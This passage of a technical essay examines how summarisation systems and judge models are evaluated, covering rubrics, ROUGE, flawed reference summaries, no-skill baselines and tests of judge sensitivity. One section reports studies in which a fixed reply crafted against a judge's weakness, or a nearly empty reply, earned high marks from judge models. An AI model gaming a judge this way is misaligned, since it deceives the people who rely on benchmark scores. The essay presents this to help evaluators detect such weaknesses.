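Because such studies are expensive, most evaluations instead have people or judge models mark qualities that a useful summary should have. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) uses four, each marked from 1 to 5. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) also uses four, each marked from 1 to 7. The paper describes training models at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts, and its criterion is how faithfully a summary conveys the post to someone who can read only the summary.

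| Quality | Fabbri and colleagues | Stiennon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | "Relevance": important content only, with marks off for redundancy and excess | "Coverage": the information a reader needs to understand the situation |
| Faithfulness | "Consistency": the source supports every statement | "Accuracy": nothing that the post lacks or contradicts, and nothing misleading |
| Organisation | "Coherence": the sentences build into an organised whole | "Coherence": easy to understand on its own and free of English errors |
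| Sentence quality | "Fluency": no errors of grammar, formatting or capitalisation | Included in coherence |
| Overall | Not marked | "Overall quality": how well the summary represents the post |

The two sets can lead to different marks for a padded summary, although they look almost interchangeable. A rater following Stiennon and colleagues' rubric could give it 7 for coverage, since only missing information lowers that mark, while one following Fabbri and colleagues' definition should mark it down for the padding.

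How much an error should lower the score also depends on the summary's purpose. Under Stiennon and colleagues' rubric for accuracy, a summary with even a minor unsupported detail can get at most 5, and one with a substantial unsupported statement gets about 4. A gap of about one point may be reasonable for Reddit posts, but it is too small for a doctor's note, where a wrong dose is much worse than a wrong weekday.

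Under a tight length limit, coverage and faithfulness can also conflict. In one of Stiennon and colleagues' examples, a woman whose mother had left when she was a teenager wrote about her anxiety over shopping for a wedding dress and about problems with her bridal party. One summary mentioned both subjects but said she had doubts about trying on dresses, which she had not quite said. The other was accurate but left out most of the post, saying only that she expected to cry and offend her mother-in-law. Four raters preferred the first summary and three preferred the second. Someone advising her would probably want the first, but someone quoting her would need the second.

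Raters may not apply a definition even when it is written down. Fabbri and colleagues told their experts that a fluent summary should have no capitalisation errors, but the experts gave a summary entirely in lower case 5 out of 5 for fluency. The language models in Haldar and colleagues' study may therefore have followed the written definition more closely than the experts did.

### What a rater can judge without the source

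Hardy, Narayan and Vlachos (2019), in *HIGHRES*, separated the qualities that raters need the source to judge from those they can judge from the summary alone. Raters saw both the summary and the source when they judged coverage and whether the summary contained only important information. A heat map on the source showed which passages other people had highlighted as most important, up to a word limit. Raters saw only the summary when they judged fluency and clarity. A summary is clear if the reader can tell who and what each phrase refers to. Hardy and colleagues found little correlation between clarity and fluency.

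Fluency, clarity and coherence are the easiest qualities to achieve without being able to summarise, because a text can have all three without any connection to the source. A well-organised note about an imaginary patient would deserve full marks for them. Language models also learn to write fluently from their general training. Of the 16 systems from 2017 to 2019 that Fabbri and colleagues' experts rated, 14 scored above 4.4 out of 5 for fluency. Their scores for relevance ranged from 3.15 to 4.27.

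Readability formulas have the same weakness in a purer form. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Quality Evaluation Methods for Text Summarization*, included the Flesch Reading Ease score among their measures:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Scores usually fall between 0 and 100, and higher scores mean easier text. A text of five-word sentences with only one-syllable words would score 117, even if it made no sense.

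Judging a summary without its source is still useful. Stiennon and colleagues had raters write down how they understood each summary before they saw the post. This revealed ambiguities that a rater who already knew the post might have missed, and it put raters in the same position as the reader in the paper's criterion, who had not seen the post. But someone then has to read the post to check whether that understanding was right.

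### When length and format are part of the claim

A summary is by definition short, and how short it should be depends on the reader, though these evaluations often treat length as a nuisance. Stiennon and colleagues kept only posts whose human-written summaries had between 24 and 48 tokens. Their trained models tended to write summaries near the upper limit, which explained part of the models' advantage over the human-written summaries. Using the whole allowance is part of the skill if the claim is that a system writes the most useful summary possible in 48 tokens, but the extra words are an unfair advantage if the claim is that it is better at picking out what matters.

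In *What Makes a Good and Useful Summary?*, ter Hoeve, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2020) surveyed 82 students at Dutch universities about summaries that other people had made for them, or that they would have liked to have. The vast majority described summaries with features such as headings, diagrams or special formatting, and many wanted more of these. If the claim is that a system helps students to revise, the test should therefore measure headings too.

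Headings had the opposite effect in a legal benchmark. In *GAVEL*, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) asked language models for narrative summaries of American civil-rights lawsuits and had a judge model compare their style with that of summaries by legal experts. GPT-5 often divided its summaries into sections anyway, and it got the lowest style score of 12 models. This result counts against GPT-5 if the claim is that it writes like these experts or follows instructions, but it has little bearing on whether GPT-5 understood the case. The style score is also unreliable, since even the best of the five judge models tried agreed with human ratings of style at a kappa of only 0.157, where 0 is chance.

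Even if the claim covers headings, a system can put them above the wrong content. ter Hoeve and colleagues suggest asking people to imagine a specific task, such as studying for an exam, and to choose which of two summaries has the more useful style or coverage for it. This is an easy way to tie the judgement to a purpose, but it measures how useful people expect a summary to be. A neat layout could raise that expectation without improving their exam marks.

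### ROUGE and reference summaries

The oldest automatic measures in common use compare a summary with a reference summary, usually one written by a person. ROUGE counts the words or word sequences that the two share. For sequences of n words, its recall is:

ROUGE-N recall = Σ min(count in reference, count in summary) / Σ (count in reference)

Both sums run over the distinct n-word sequences in the reference. Suppose the reference is "The council rejected the plan to close the library." One system writes a false summary, "The council approved the plan to close the library." This matches eight of the nine words in the reference and six of its eight two-word sequences, so ROUGE-1 recall is 0.89 and ROUGE-2 recall is 0.75. Another system writes a true summary, "Councillors voted to keep the branch open." This scores far lower, at 0.22 and 0, because it matches only "to" and one "the".

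Adding words to a summary also can't lower its recall, so researchers often combine recall with precision, the share of the summary's words that match the reference, in an F1 score (the harmonic mean of the two). This discourages padding but doesn't fix the problem with "approved".

Such extreme cases are rare, and ROUGE scores carry some information about quality. Fabbri and colleagues used ROUGE with 11 reference summaries per article to rank systems, then compared that ranking with their experts' ranking. For relevance, Kendall's tau (1 if two rankings agree on every pair of systems, −1 if they agree on none) was 0.41 for ROUGE-1, so ROUGE-1 and the experts ranked roughly 71% of pairs in the same order. For coherence, tau was only 0.25.

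ROUGE seems to become less useful as systems improve. In pairs of summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' weaker models, the summary that raters preferred had the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time. For their best models, this fell to about 50%, which is chance. The highest achievable rate is well below 100%, since raters agreed with each other only about 72% of the time.

BERTScore is meant to fix the problem with synonyms. It uses a language model to represent each word in context as a list of numbers, then matches words in the two texts whose numbers are similar. "Councillors" can then count towards "council". But "approved" and "rejected" also appear in similar contexts, so the measure may still miss the reversal. It also compares the summary with the same reference, which may be poor.

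One reference can't include everything worth saying, so a system may lose marks for choosing different but equally important content. References also contain errors. XSum is a collection of one-sentence news summaries. *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems* (Gigant, Guinaudeau and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that 76.9% of XSum's human-written references had at least one word of content that the article did not support. A system that learned to invent similar details would sometimes score higher for it.

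### The first three sentences of the news

The best-known example of bad references is CNN/DailyMail, for years a standard dataset for training and testing summarisers. Its references are the bullet-point highlights published alongside news articles. Stiennon and colleagues had raters score these references out of 7, along with a trivial alternative, the first three sentences of the article. The references averaged 5.54 and the first three sentences 6.23. The opening sentences were about 50% longer, but they still scored slightly higher after an adjustment for length.

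The researchers suspected a mistake and checked 143 of the judgements, but found that the raters had good reasons for their marks. In 20 cases, raters had preferred the article's opening sentences to the reference by three points or more. Of those 20 references, 13 left out a key point, often because the highlights were written for readers who had already seen the headline, which the dataset omits. Ten contained information that wasn't in the article.

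Fabbri and colleagues' experts also independently rated the articles' first three sentences above the reference summaries, both for coherence (4.16 against 3.26) and for relevance (4.14 against 3.77). Some references included links and teasers for other articles, and many were incoherent because they were made by stringing bullet points together.

Raters would therefore have scored a system that imitated these reference summaries perfectly below a program that copied an article's first three sentences, so high similarity to the references was poor evidence of good summarising. Better references would not have solved the whole problem, because journalists usually put the main points first. Even with flawless ratings, it would be hard to tell a system that finds the main point from one that copies the opening. Stiennon and colleagues trained on Reddit posts instead, partly because simple copying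 did badly on them.

In Fabbri and colleagues' study, three of the newer systems scored higher for relevance than an article's first three sentences, but only slightly. Anyone who uses news articles to support a general claim about summarising should therefore also test documents whose main points come later.

### Faithfulness classifiers, raters and judge models

Faithfulness classifiers avoid bad references by comparing the summary with the source. SummaC, for example, splits both into sentences, scores each pair with a model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and combines the scores. This can detect that "approved" contradicts "rejected", but it may be less reliable for a correct statement that draws on several source sentences. Like Vectara's hallucination rate, it doesn't measure omissions.

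Nguyen and colleagues compared automatic measures with ratings by master's students of summaries of 30 patents. ROUGE-2, BERTScore and SummaC all failed to match the students' ratings, while a judge model came close. The study focused on evaluation without reference summaries, which ROUGE and BERTScore were not designed for, so it is not a fair test of those two. The result is more damaging for SummaC, which doesn't need a reference. (Overlap with the source can also rival such classifiers, which is a reason to run simple copying systems through them.)

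Human ratings are the usual standard for judging all these measures, but they vary too. In SummEval, experts' marks had almost no correlation with crowd workers' marks. The crowd workers tended to give a summary similar marks for all four qualities, perhaps because their general impression influenced each one. The experts disagreed with each other a lot at first, but their Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71 after a second round in which they could see each other's scores and reconsider outliers. Some of that increase came from correcting obvious mistakes, but some may reflect a wish to agree. All three experts had written about summarisation, which makes them good at spotting faults but not typical newspaper readers.

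Judge models are cheaper, but they need instructions that state the claim. *AgenticSum* (2026) has a judge model mark summaries of clinical documents from 1 to 5 for hallucination, factual consistency, completeness and coherence, using only the source and no outside medical knowledge. That restriction makes sense for faithfulness, but the prompt defines completeness as coverage of "core clinical information" without specifying what is core or for whom. A surgeon and a pharmacist would disagree about what is core, and the prompt leaves the judge model to choose. The best mark is 1 for hallucination but 5 for the other criteria, so a judge model that gives high numbers to good work would score hallucination backwards.

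How well a judge model performs depends on the kind of document. Gigant and colleagues compared Gemini 1.5 Flash and ROUGE-1 with human rankings of systems by relevance. These are their rank correlations:

| Documents | Judge model | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| News articles (SummEval) | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Scientific papers | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Government reports | 0.63 | 0.92 |

Someone who tested only on news would have concluded that the judge model was clearly better. The two collections of long documents are small, with 12 systems and 18 documents each, and newer judge models may handle long documents better. Still, validating a judge model on news articles doesn't show that it can mark government reports.

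### Long and specialist documents

Recent benchmarks have moved towards documents that are harder to summarise than news. Dou and colleagues chose 100 lawsuits, each with roughly 32,000 to 512,000 tokens of court documents. To reduce the risk of contamination, they chose mostly lawsuits filed in 2025. They used a list of 26 items designed by legal experts, such as the filing date, the parties and the terms of any settlement, rather than asking for an overall verdict. A judge model extracts these items from both the system's summary and an expert's summary, then compares the two sets.

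The best of the 12 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an F1 score of 59.1, with a precision of 66.6% and a recall of 55.3%. It almost always got the filing date right but scored between 0 and 0.12 out of 1 on the three items about settlements. Only eight of the cases had settlement terms, so the settlement scores are weak estimates. The models are also more than a year old. The benchmark is still a useful example of how to state a claim, because anyone who disagrees about what a legal summary should contain can point to an item on the list.

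Dou and colleagues conclude that the models' main fault is leaving out facts rather than inventing them. The figures support this, but the precision score doesn't measure faithfulness. It penalizes a true fact that the expert left out just as it penalizes an invented one, so the rate of invention is probably lower than 66.6% precision suggests.

The low recall is harder to interpret. On the longest cases, the experts wrote about 1,200 words, while most of the commercial models wrote 500 to 800. The models may have failed to find the missing facts, or they may have found them and left them out to keep the summary short. Dou and colleagues also had models read the cases in pieces and update the list as they went. Recall was 28 points higher than the average for the top five models' summaries, so the facts could be found. But this method also collected many wrong values, and it didn't have to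 produce a readable summary. Giving every system the same word limit as the experts would help distinguish between the two explanations.

A fixed list also has gaps. Of the experts' summaries, 78% included facts that were not on it, 6.8 on average, and Dou and colleagues score these separately. But making a list is fairly quick. For medical reviews, a biology undergraduate drew up 29 items in eight hours, starting from the publisher's guidelines for plain-language summaries.

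Rating summaries of specialist documents also requires more expertise. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) presents 180 summaries of 30 patents with human ratings. One patent defined RIBS as "Radio Interface Based Synchronization", and an older model turned this into "bribs coordination". An engineer would immediately recognize this as nonsense, but a crowd worker might mistake it for jargon.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

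The table lists some claims that people might mean by "summarises well", with the evidence each would need. For each claim, a shortcut could earn a good score on a carelessly designed test.

| Claim | Required evidence | Tempting shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| It adds nothing unsupported | Someone who knows the subject checks every statement against the source | Copy sentences, or say very little |
| It includes what this reader needs | A list of important content, made before seeing the summaries, and a fixed length limit | Write more |
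| It finds the main point wherever it appears | Documents whose main points come late or are spread over several passages | Copy the opening |
| People can understand it without the source | Readers explain what they understood, and someone checks this against the source | Write fluently about anything |
| It helps students to revise | Exam results with and without the summaries | Add headings and bold type |
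| Another doctor could take over from the note | Doctors make the same decisions from the note as from the transcript | Imitate the layout of a good note |

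## Running systems that lack the skill

The quickest way to test whether a shortcut works is to build a system that uses only that shortcut. Such a system is called a no-skill baseline because it is built to lack the capability the evaluation claims to measure. For example, a program that copies the opening of every article can't find a main point that comes later. If it scores well anyway, other systems could also score well without that ability. Most no-skill baselines take a few lines of code and are no harder to score than another model.

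A baseline also measures how often one kind of unskilled system gets a high score, which is one of the inputs to Bayes' rule. Exam-style tests have baselines that answer without seeing the question, and agent tests have baseline agents that do nothing. Nobody can guess a summary at random, so the baseline score in summarisation has to come from systems that produce text.

### Five systems that can't summarise

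Each of the systems below is good at something. A high score casts doubt on a test only if the system lacks the skill the test claims to measure.

| System | High marks it deserves | What other high marks would expose |
|---|---|---|
| The same text for every document | Fluency | The judge gives marks for text with no content from the source |
| The opening sentences | Faithfulness, fluency | The main points come first |
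| Random sentences from the source | Faithfulness, mostly | Any text from the source earns marks |
| The whole source | Faithfulness, coverage | Nothing limits length |
| A fluent summary of a different article | Fluency, coherence | Good prose makes up for wrong content |

A fixed text might read, "This article describes an important development, gives some background and considers what may happen next." Nearly every news article supports that sentence, so it would do very well on any measure that counts only unsupported statements, such as Vectara's hallucination rate. But it includes none of the article's specific content, so a judge model that gives it 3 out of 5 for coverage is not measuring coverage.

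The opening-sentence and random-sentence baselines are most informative together. If the opening scores much higher, the documents probably put their main points first, and the remedy is to choose different documents. If both score well, the scoring rule is at fault. *BriefMe* (2025), a benchmark built from briefs filed at the US Supreme Court, includes both baselines. Models write a heading that sums up a section's argument, and a judge model, o3-mini, scores it from 1 to 5. The section's first sentence and a random sentence both averaged 2.1, while GPT-4o averaged 4.2, or 4.3 when the prompt included worked examples, so copying the opening is not much of a shortcut on this test. The lawyers' own headings averaged 4.0, but that figure is inflated because the researchers had already used the same judge model to discard headings that scored 3 or lower. Before that, the average was 3.5.

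The faithfulness classifier SummaC gave very different results. Working sentence by sentence, it gave random sentences 90.1 and the lawyers' headings 35.5. A copied sentence deserves a high faithfulness score, so the 90.1 is not a fault in itself. The 35.5 is more worrying because it suggests that SummaC gives lower scores when writers put an argument in their own words. Lawyers write briefs to persuade, so some headings may have overstated the text below them, but that probably doesn't explain a gap of 55 points. The scores also depend heavily on the setting. When SummaC worked paragraph by paragraph, random sentences got 35.2 and the lawyers' headings got 38.0.

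Judge models may also favour copied openings. In *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025), a judge model preferred a base model to a version trained on example summaries, although the base model largely copied the first paragraph of its sources. The judge preferred a third system, trained by reinforcement learning, to both. The paper suggests that the copied text read more smoothly, but the prompt had asked which summary was more "topically aligned" with the sources, and a copied first paragraph is on topic. Including the first paragraph itself as a competitor would have shown how much of the preference for the base model came from copying.

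Measures of coverage commonly reward a system for copying the whole source. Gigant and colleagues designed a measure that weights each word or phrase in the source by importance and adds up the weights of those that appear in the summary. They point out that the full document would get the highest possible score, so they multiply the score by a length penalty, which also brought the measure's ranking of systems closer to human rankings. A program could still do well by picking out the sentences with the most heavily weighted phrases. They don't consider this a serious problem because such a summary would score lower on other measures, such as fluency, but this defense holds only if people report those measures too.

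A developer can test a judge by pairing each of a system's real summaries with the wrong article. Marks for fluency should stay the same, while marks for faithfulness and coverage should fall almost to the minimum. If coverage falls only from 4.5 to 3.5 on a scale that starts at 1, most of the original mark did not depend on the article. Two articles about the same budget make a better pair than unrelated ones, since a single word may be enough to show that a summary of a football report doesn't belong with an article about a budget.

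Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, used the same method to check part of their scoring. A small language model decided whether a judge's complaint about a text matched an error that people had marked in it. To test the model, they paired each complaint with an error from a different text. The model accepted none of 298 such pairs in one dataset and 3 of 300 in another, so it wasn't accepting complaints just because they were of a plausible kind.

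### Hiding the source from the judge

A developer can also keep the summaries the same but withhold the source from the judge. If the faithfulness scores hardly change, they must depend on something other than the source, such as how careful the summary sounds.

Kumar and colleagues tested three judge models in this way on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims that the judge flags and the share of supported claims that it leaves alone. Guessing gives 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Their prices differed by a factor of 10 or more, but the most expensive judge without the document still scored lower than the cheapest judge with it.

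The scores without the document are slightly above chance, presumably because some errors contradict common knowledge. Other errors can't be detected without the document. In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, a user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house, and the system replied that the passages it had retrieved did not say. In fact, one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge shown only the reply, which sounds suitably cautious, approved it three times out of three. The judge flagged the error when it could also read the passages.

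A reference summary is a poor substitute for the source. On news summaries, a judge given a correct reference summary but no article had a balanced accuracy of 0.552, compared with 0.565 when given neither. A judge that relies on a reference can't distinguish an invented detail from a true one that the reference omits. But the judge may not need the whole source. In another of the experiments, giving the judge only the most relevant 11% of the source preserved 98% of its ability to find errors. This should work only for judging faithfulness, because judging coverage requires finding what the summary left out, which could be anywhere in the document.

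A developer who tries this on a new evaluation should compare the marks for individual summaries as well as the ranking of systems. The ranking might stay the same without the source even if the evaluation is sound, because the systems that write best may also make the fewest errors.

### A new floor

Once several baselines have scores, the best of them replaces chance as the floor. A developer can then work out how far a system has got from the floor to the maximum:

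(score − best no-skill score) / (maximum − best no-skill score)

Kappa uses the same formula, with chance agreement in place of the no-skill score. On the scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4o's 4.3 for legal headings is 83% of the way from the bottom to the top, but 76% of the way from the no-skill score of 2.1 to the top. The correction is small for a good system but matters more for weak ones. Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, averaged 2.0 when its prompt included worked examples. That is slightly worse than a random sentence, though without this comparison it would look like a little skill.

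These percentages depend on the assumption that every step on the scale is worth the same, so they are useful mainly as a warning. The floor also applies only to one set of documents, one scoring rule and one length limit, and changing any of them means rerunning the baselines. A low floor rules out only the shortcuts that somebody has tried, and adding another baseline can raise the floor but not lower it.

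### One reply to every instruction

AlpacaEval 2.0 tests general-purpose chatbots by comparing their replies to 805 instructions with those of a reference model. A version of GPT-4 judges the replies, and the main result is a length-controlled win rate, the share of comparisons the system wins after a statistical adjustment for the length of its replies. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, submitted a program that gave the same reply to every instruction. It reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%, while the best verified result for a real model at the time was 57.5%.

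The reply's win rate was 76.9% before the length adjustment, which raised it because the reply was short. Similar fixed replies also beat the best real models on two other popular tests, scoring 83.0% against 82.6% on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 against 8.96 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

However, the successful reply was designed to exploit a weakness in the judge, and no ordinary chatbot would produce it by accident. Zheng and colleagues also tried fixed replies that relied only on persuasive wording, such as a statement that the reply was accurate, relevant and complete. These won less than 1% of comparisons.

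AlpacaEval 2.0 therefore has two floors, and the one below 1% is excellent for a company testing its own models in good faith. On a public leaderboard, where a high position is worth money, the relevant floor is 86.5%, and no score means much until someone has read the replies. A reader would immediately notice 805 identical replies, but Zheng and colleagues warn that a determined cheat could make them less obvious.

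Newer judges have had related problems. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 4 Sonnet sometimes accepted nearly empty replies as correct answers. GPT-4o did so up to 35% of the time. The paper also presents judge models trained to resist such replies, so the weakness is at least partly fixable. All of these judges are now more than a year old, and their failure rates are weak evidence of how current judges perform. An evaluator can test a current judge in minutes by sending it a few replies that are empty or the same for every question.

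### Testing the scoring rule

A scoring rule can have a no-skill rival too. Here the question is whether a measure that knows nothing about faithfulness can rank systems as well as one designed to detect it. Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, tried this with density, which is roughly the average length of the passages that a summary copies from its source. The usual formula gives long passages extra weight:

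density = Σ (words in each copied passage)² / (words in the summary)

In the library example used for ROUGE, the source could contain the sentence "The council rejected the plan to close the library." The false summary changes only "rejected" to "approved". It copies one passage of two words and one of six, so its density is (4 + 36) / 9, or 4.4. The true summary, "Councillors voted to keep the branch open", copies only two single words, so its density is 2 / 7, or 0.3. Like ROUGE, density doesn't distinguish true summaries from false ones. It can still correlate with human ratings over a large set of summaries, because systems that copy more tend to invent fewer details.

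Durmus and colleagues call an attribute like this a spurious correlate. It is correlated with human judgements on the data that researchers use to validate a measure, but not on a carefully constructed test set. They illustrate this with chatbot replies. If half of the validation data is professional writing and half is ungrammatical nonsense, a grammar checker will look like an excellent judge of conversation. A measure is then spuriously correlated with the attribute if it meets two conditions:

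1. The measure is highly correlated with human judgements on the validation data, but not on the test set.
2. The measure is still correlated with the attribute on the test set.

They compared density with two trained measures of faithfulness, FactCC and DAE, using the expert ratings of 16 summarisers in SummEval. The table gives the share of system pairs that each measure ranked in the same order as the experts. The last column covers only the systems that were faithful without copying long passages, defined as a faithfulness rating above 4.5 out of 5 and a density below 30.

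| Measure | All systems | Faithful systems that copied less |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |

On the full set, the trained measures do well, but density does just as well. Some comparisons were also very easy because one of the 16 "systems" was the first three sentences of the article, which are entirely copied and therefore almost certain to be faithful. This system appears in 15 of the 120 pairs.

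In the last column, all three measures were less than 50% accurate, which is worse than tossing a coin. Any measure will do worse on systems that are close together, but that should pull its accuracy towards 50%, not below it. Either more copying went with slightly lower ratings in this group, or the group was so small that a few pairs made the difference. In both cases, these measures would not have helped anyone choose between good modern systems.

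DAE and FactCC were probably relying on copying. DAE's scores for single summaries had a correlation of 0.76 with density but only 0.38 with the experts' ratings, and for FactCC the figures were 0.59 and 0.36. These figures come from the full collection, while the second condition strictly requires the correlation with density to hold on the test set. But Durmus and colleagues also trained a new measure in a way that discouraged it from using density, and accuracy rose to 85.3% on all pairs and 59.2% on the difficult ones. The second figure is still not much better than chance, but the improvement suggests that the reliance on copying was part of the problem.

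Few people would choose FactCC or DAE today, and judge models may have other weaknesses. The check is still worth running with any judge because density takes almost no time to compute. Most current systems write in their own words, so they belong in the last column of the table.

### Checking the labels that validate the judge

Developers usually test a judge model by measuring how often it agrees with existing labels, which typically mark the better of two replies. High agreement is evidence of skill only if the labels are hard to predict without judging quality.

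In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether judges notice edits to a claim, but they also audited five public label sets. They trained simple predictors that used only surface features: length, punctuation, formatting, short sequences of characters and the number of hedging words. In the chance-corrected columns below, 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect agreement.

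| Label set | Pairs predicted correctly | Pairs, chance-corrected | Single replies, chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (human votes) | 67.4% | 0.348 | 0.300 |
| RewardBench | 62.4% | 0.249 | 0.303 |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% | 0.248 | 0.200 |
| RM-Bench | 54.7% | 0.095 | 0.221 |
| HelpSteer2 | no pairs | no pairs | 0.068 |

Chen and colleagues sum this up as 55% to 67% of the labels in five sets, but the range covers only four, since HelpSteer2 has no pairs. They also argue that the sets look sound when a predictor is given one reply at a time and that the problem appears only with pairs. The table doesn't support this very well, because the contrast comes largely from comparing a chance-corrected figure with a raw percentage. On the same scale, prediction from pairs was better than prediction from single replies for two sets and worse for the other two.

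A judge that agrees with 67% of the votes in MT-Bench has still done no better than a predictor that can't follow the conversation. Chen and colleagues propose reporting a set's "validation power", which is human agreement with the labels minus the best surface predictor's agreement with them. People don't agree perfectly with each other, so a judge may have less room to beat the predictor than the gap between 67% and 100% suggests. Stiennon and colleagues' raters agreed with each other about 72% of the time on summaries. If MT-Bench's voters agreed at the same rate, a judge would have only about five points in which to show that it was using more than surface features.

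The percentages call for caution for two reasons. First, the predictors were trained on part of each label set, and judge models normally aren't, so a judge with the same score may have reached it by a more legitimate method. Second, some of what the predictors learned was specific to each set. Only two combinations of sets had labels similar enough to train on one and test on the other, and in those tests the chance-corrected scores fell to 0.157 and 0.109.

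RewardBench shows how an attempt to remove a shortcut can create a new one. It tests reward models, which score replies during the training of other models and are known to favour long ones. According to Chen and colleagues, its designers required the better reply in each pair to be no longer than the worse one. The requirement can't have been met throughout, because the better reply is longer in 40.3% of pairs. But a reward model that always preferred the shorter reply would still be right 59.7% of the time, which is better than chance.

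The overall figure also hides larger imbalances within categories. *Foundational Autoraters* (2024) gives the share of pairs in which the longer reply is better: 79.1% for ordinary chat, 41.9% for safety, 35.7% for coding, 29.6% for difficult chat and 6.5% for maths. A system that could only recognise the kind of question, and chose the longer reply in ordinary chat and the shorter one everywhere else, would be right about 73% of the time on average across the five categories.

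The tool *UNMASK* (2026) found similar clues in RewardBench 2 without being told what to look for. In the part that tests whether replies stay on the subject, nine of the ten strongest clues were features such as length and formatting rather than words. In the safety part, an apologetic refusal predicted the label perfectly. That clue is harder to dismiss as irrelevant, because refusing a dangerous request is often correct. The tool found no clues in the part that tests whether replies follow precise instructions, though it may have missed clues it can't express.

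The same question about what counts as a shortcut applies to MT-Bench. Its labels are votes by people, who may simply like longer and better-formatted replies. Chen and colleagues can't say whether the predictor exploited a flaw in the votes or picked up a real preference. That preference is part of what a judge should predict if the claim is that it predicts which reply people will choose, but the votes are poor evidence that a judge recognises correct replies. RM-Bench avoids much of this difficulty by writing each reply in three styles and comparing them in every combination, so style can't reveal the label. Of the four benchmarks, RM-Bench has the score closest to chance, at 54.7%.

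### A shortcut that nobody takes

A baseline that scores well shows that a system could have taken a shortcut, but not that any real system did. Srikanth and Rudinger make this objection in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022). The paper is about natural language inference, a task in which a model reads a premise and decides whether a second sentence follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. On a standard dataset for this task, a model trained on the second sentence alone was right 70% of the time, about twice what guessing would give. A model that also saw the premise was right 91% of the time. Results like the 70% had led other researchers to doubt that models trained on such data reason about the premise at all.

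Srikanth and Rudinger tested this directly by taking examples that a simple model had already got right and editing the premise so that the correct answer changed. In one example, the second sentence says that a girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise put her in a green field, which makes the sentence false, and the edited premise put her in the Sahara. A model that ignored the premise would repeat its old answer and be wrong every time. The full model was right on about 73% of the edited examples from the standard dataset and about 75% of those from a related one.

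The full model had therefore learned to use the premise, although it could have scored fairly well on the data without it. But it didn't always use the premise, and when the edit changed the correct answer from "neither" to "follows", accuracy was only 42%. A later study of more tasks and datasets, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), found that models trained on full inputs may still rely on the shortcut, depending on the task and the data.

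Suppose that on a summarization test, the articles' opening sentences average 4.2 for coverage and a new system's summaries average 4.3. The system may be copying the openings, or it may be finding the main points in articles that happen to start with them. Its score is therefore weak evidence of skill, though not evidence of cheating. Measuring how much of each summary comes from the opening will often show which explanation is right. If it doesn't, the developer can check the system's scores on the documents whose opening sentences scored badly. A system that copies openings should score badly there too, while one that can find the main point should keep most of its score.

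## Changing the surface and changing the content

A no-skill baseline tests the evaluation as a whole, so a high score doesn't show which property of the text the judge rewarded. A developer can find out by editing a summary and checking whether the judge's mark changes when it should. Turning a summary into bullet points should not affect its mark for faithfulness, but adding an invented figure should lower it. If each edited version differs from the original in only one respect, that difference explains any change in the mark. A correlation across many different summaries is harder to interpret because, for example, the longer ones may also be better.

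### How to run the test

Suppose a newspaper reports that Millbrook council has voted to keep its library open, and that one councillor, Ann Reed, might support closing it next year if repairs cost too much. A system writes this summary: "Millbrook council has voted to keep its library open. Councillor Ann Reed said she might support closure next year if repairs prove too expensive." The table lists seven edits to the summary and how each should affect the marks a judge model gives it.

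| Edit | Example | Faithfulness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Put each sentence in a bullet point | Same | Same |
| Register | "voted to keep" becomes "resolved to retain" | Same | Same |
| Sentence order | Put Reed's remark first | Same | Same |
| Swapped name | "Ann Reed" becomes "Jane Hale" | Lower | Arguable |
| Dropped qualification | "might support" becomes "would support" | Lower | Arguable |
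| Invented figure | Add that the vote was nine to two | Lower | Same |
| Missing main point | Delete the first sentence | Same | Lower |

An edit can be irrelevant to one criterion and important to another. Everything left in the summary is still true after the first sentence is deleted, so a judge that lowers the faithfulness mark has made a mistake. Putting Reed's remark first might justify a lower coherence mark, however. The size of an edit doesn't reliably indicate its effect, since a one-word change can reverse a sentence's meaning and a complete rewrite can preserve it.

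For each criterion, the test then works as follows:

1. Collect summaries that are good enough to lose marks. An invented figure can't lower a mark that is already 1 out of 5.
2. Make one edit at a time. Call it a surface edit if it should leave the verdict alone and a content edit if it should change the verdict.
3. Show each pair to several people, along with the source, in random order and without revealing which version is the original. Ask which is less faithful, or whether they are equally faithful. Keep the pair only if most people confirm the intended effect.
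4. Have the judge score every version separately, with the same instructions and the same source.
5. Count how often the verdict stayed the same after surface edits and how often it changed after content edits.

Software can do much of this work. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that takes a developer's judge and some sample items, generates the edits and reruns the judge. Each edit comes with a prediction that the verdict will stay the same or move in a particular direction. The tool also edits the judge's instructions and scoring rubric. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) describes a similar tool, whose edits include reversals of meaning and changes in layout, wording and length. The third step still needs people, as researchers found when they tried to do without them.

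### Invariance and sensitivity

The test produces two numbers. Invariance, S, is the share of surface edits that leave the verdict unchanged. Sensitivity, R, is the share of content edits that change it. If J(x) is the judge's verdict on a text x, and T(x) is the text after an edit, then:

S = Pr[J(T(x)) = J(x)], where T is a surface edit

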